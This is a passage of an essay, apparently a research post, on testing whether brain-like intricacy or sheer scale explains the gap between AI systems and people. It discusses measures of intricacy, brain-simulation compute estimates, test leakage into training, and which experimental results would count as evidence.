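Researchers have not agreed on a measure of intricacy. Counting cell types would miss complicated wiring, and measuring the length of the system's shortest description would give random wiring the highest score. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on several scales, such as how many cell types they include and whether their connections can change. These scales are useful for comparing emulations, but they measure resemblance to a brain, and a machine could have plenty of useful structure without resembling one. Researchers could instead remove each part in turn and count only those whose loss makes the system perform worse. The count would depend on the tasks used to test performance, so researchers would have to choose them before seeing any results.

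Uncertainty about the brain's computation doesn't affect comparisons between machines, but it makes comparisons with people difficult. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s. If human neurons cost the same, a human brain would need

10¹¹ neurons × 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s = 3×10¹⁶ to 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s

This is 30 to 400 times Carlsmith's best guess. Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks, while the higher figure is an estimate of what it takes to simulate the brain's cells. An experimenter who wants to give a machine "as much computation as a person" has to choose between them. Even "equal computation" between two machines is ambiguous, because two designs that use the same number of FLOP could differ greatly in running time and cost.

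Test problems can also leak into training. Someone may have described a supposedly new puzzle online, or developers may have built practice tasks very much like it. Wider training is more likely to include something close to the test, so in the crossed experiment leaks would make selection pressure look more important than it is. It would help if a separate team that never saw the training tasks invented the test problems after all the training had ended.

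A design may also suit only one kind of training. Engineers have spent years tuning transformers to predict text, using chips, software and learning methods that suit them well. A brain-like network might need a body, a long childhood or an undiscovered learning rule, so if it did badly on text, the cause could be a poor match between design and training. Giving each combination the same amount of tuning would reduce the problem, but transformers would still benefit from all the earlier work. Testing several simple designs and several intricate ones would at least show whether the result depended on one unlucky choice.

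### Partial results that would count

Researchers can now run the crossed experiment with small networks of several sizes and measure how the benefit of a brain-like design changes with scale. If the benefit grew with computation, as the transformer's advantage over older networks did, intricacy might explain much more of the gap than small tests suggest. If the benefit shrank as the networks got bigger, that would support the view that scale makes up for a simple design.

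If a plain network learned only from varied simulated worlds, with no human text or demonstrations, and then solved unfamiliar problems with as little experience as people need, that result alone would be very strong evidence against the need for brain-like intricacy. If plain networks instead stopped improving as their training became more varied, that would be weaker evidence for intricacy, because the cause might be a poor choice of worlds rather than the networks' design.

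The most persuasive result for intricacy would be a single mechanism that helps repeatedly. If artificial dendrites or a second learning rule cut the experience needed for new kinds of task by a factor of ten, in several designs and under both narrow and varied training, that mechanism would be hard to call a by-product of evolution. If it helped only on tasks like those the animal evolved for, or only when training was already varied, the claim would have to be narrower.
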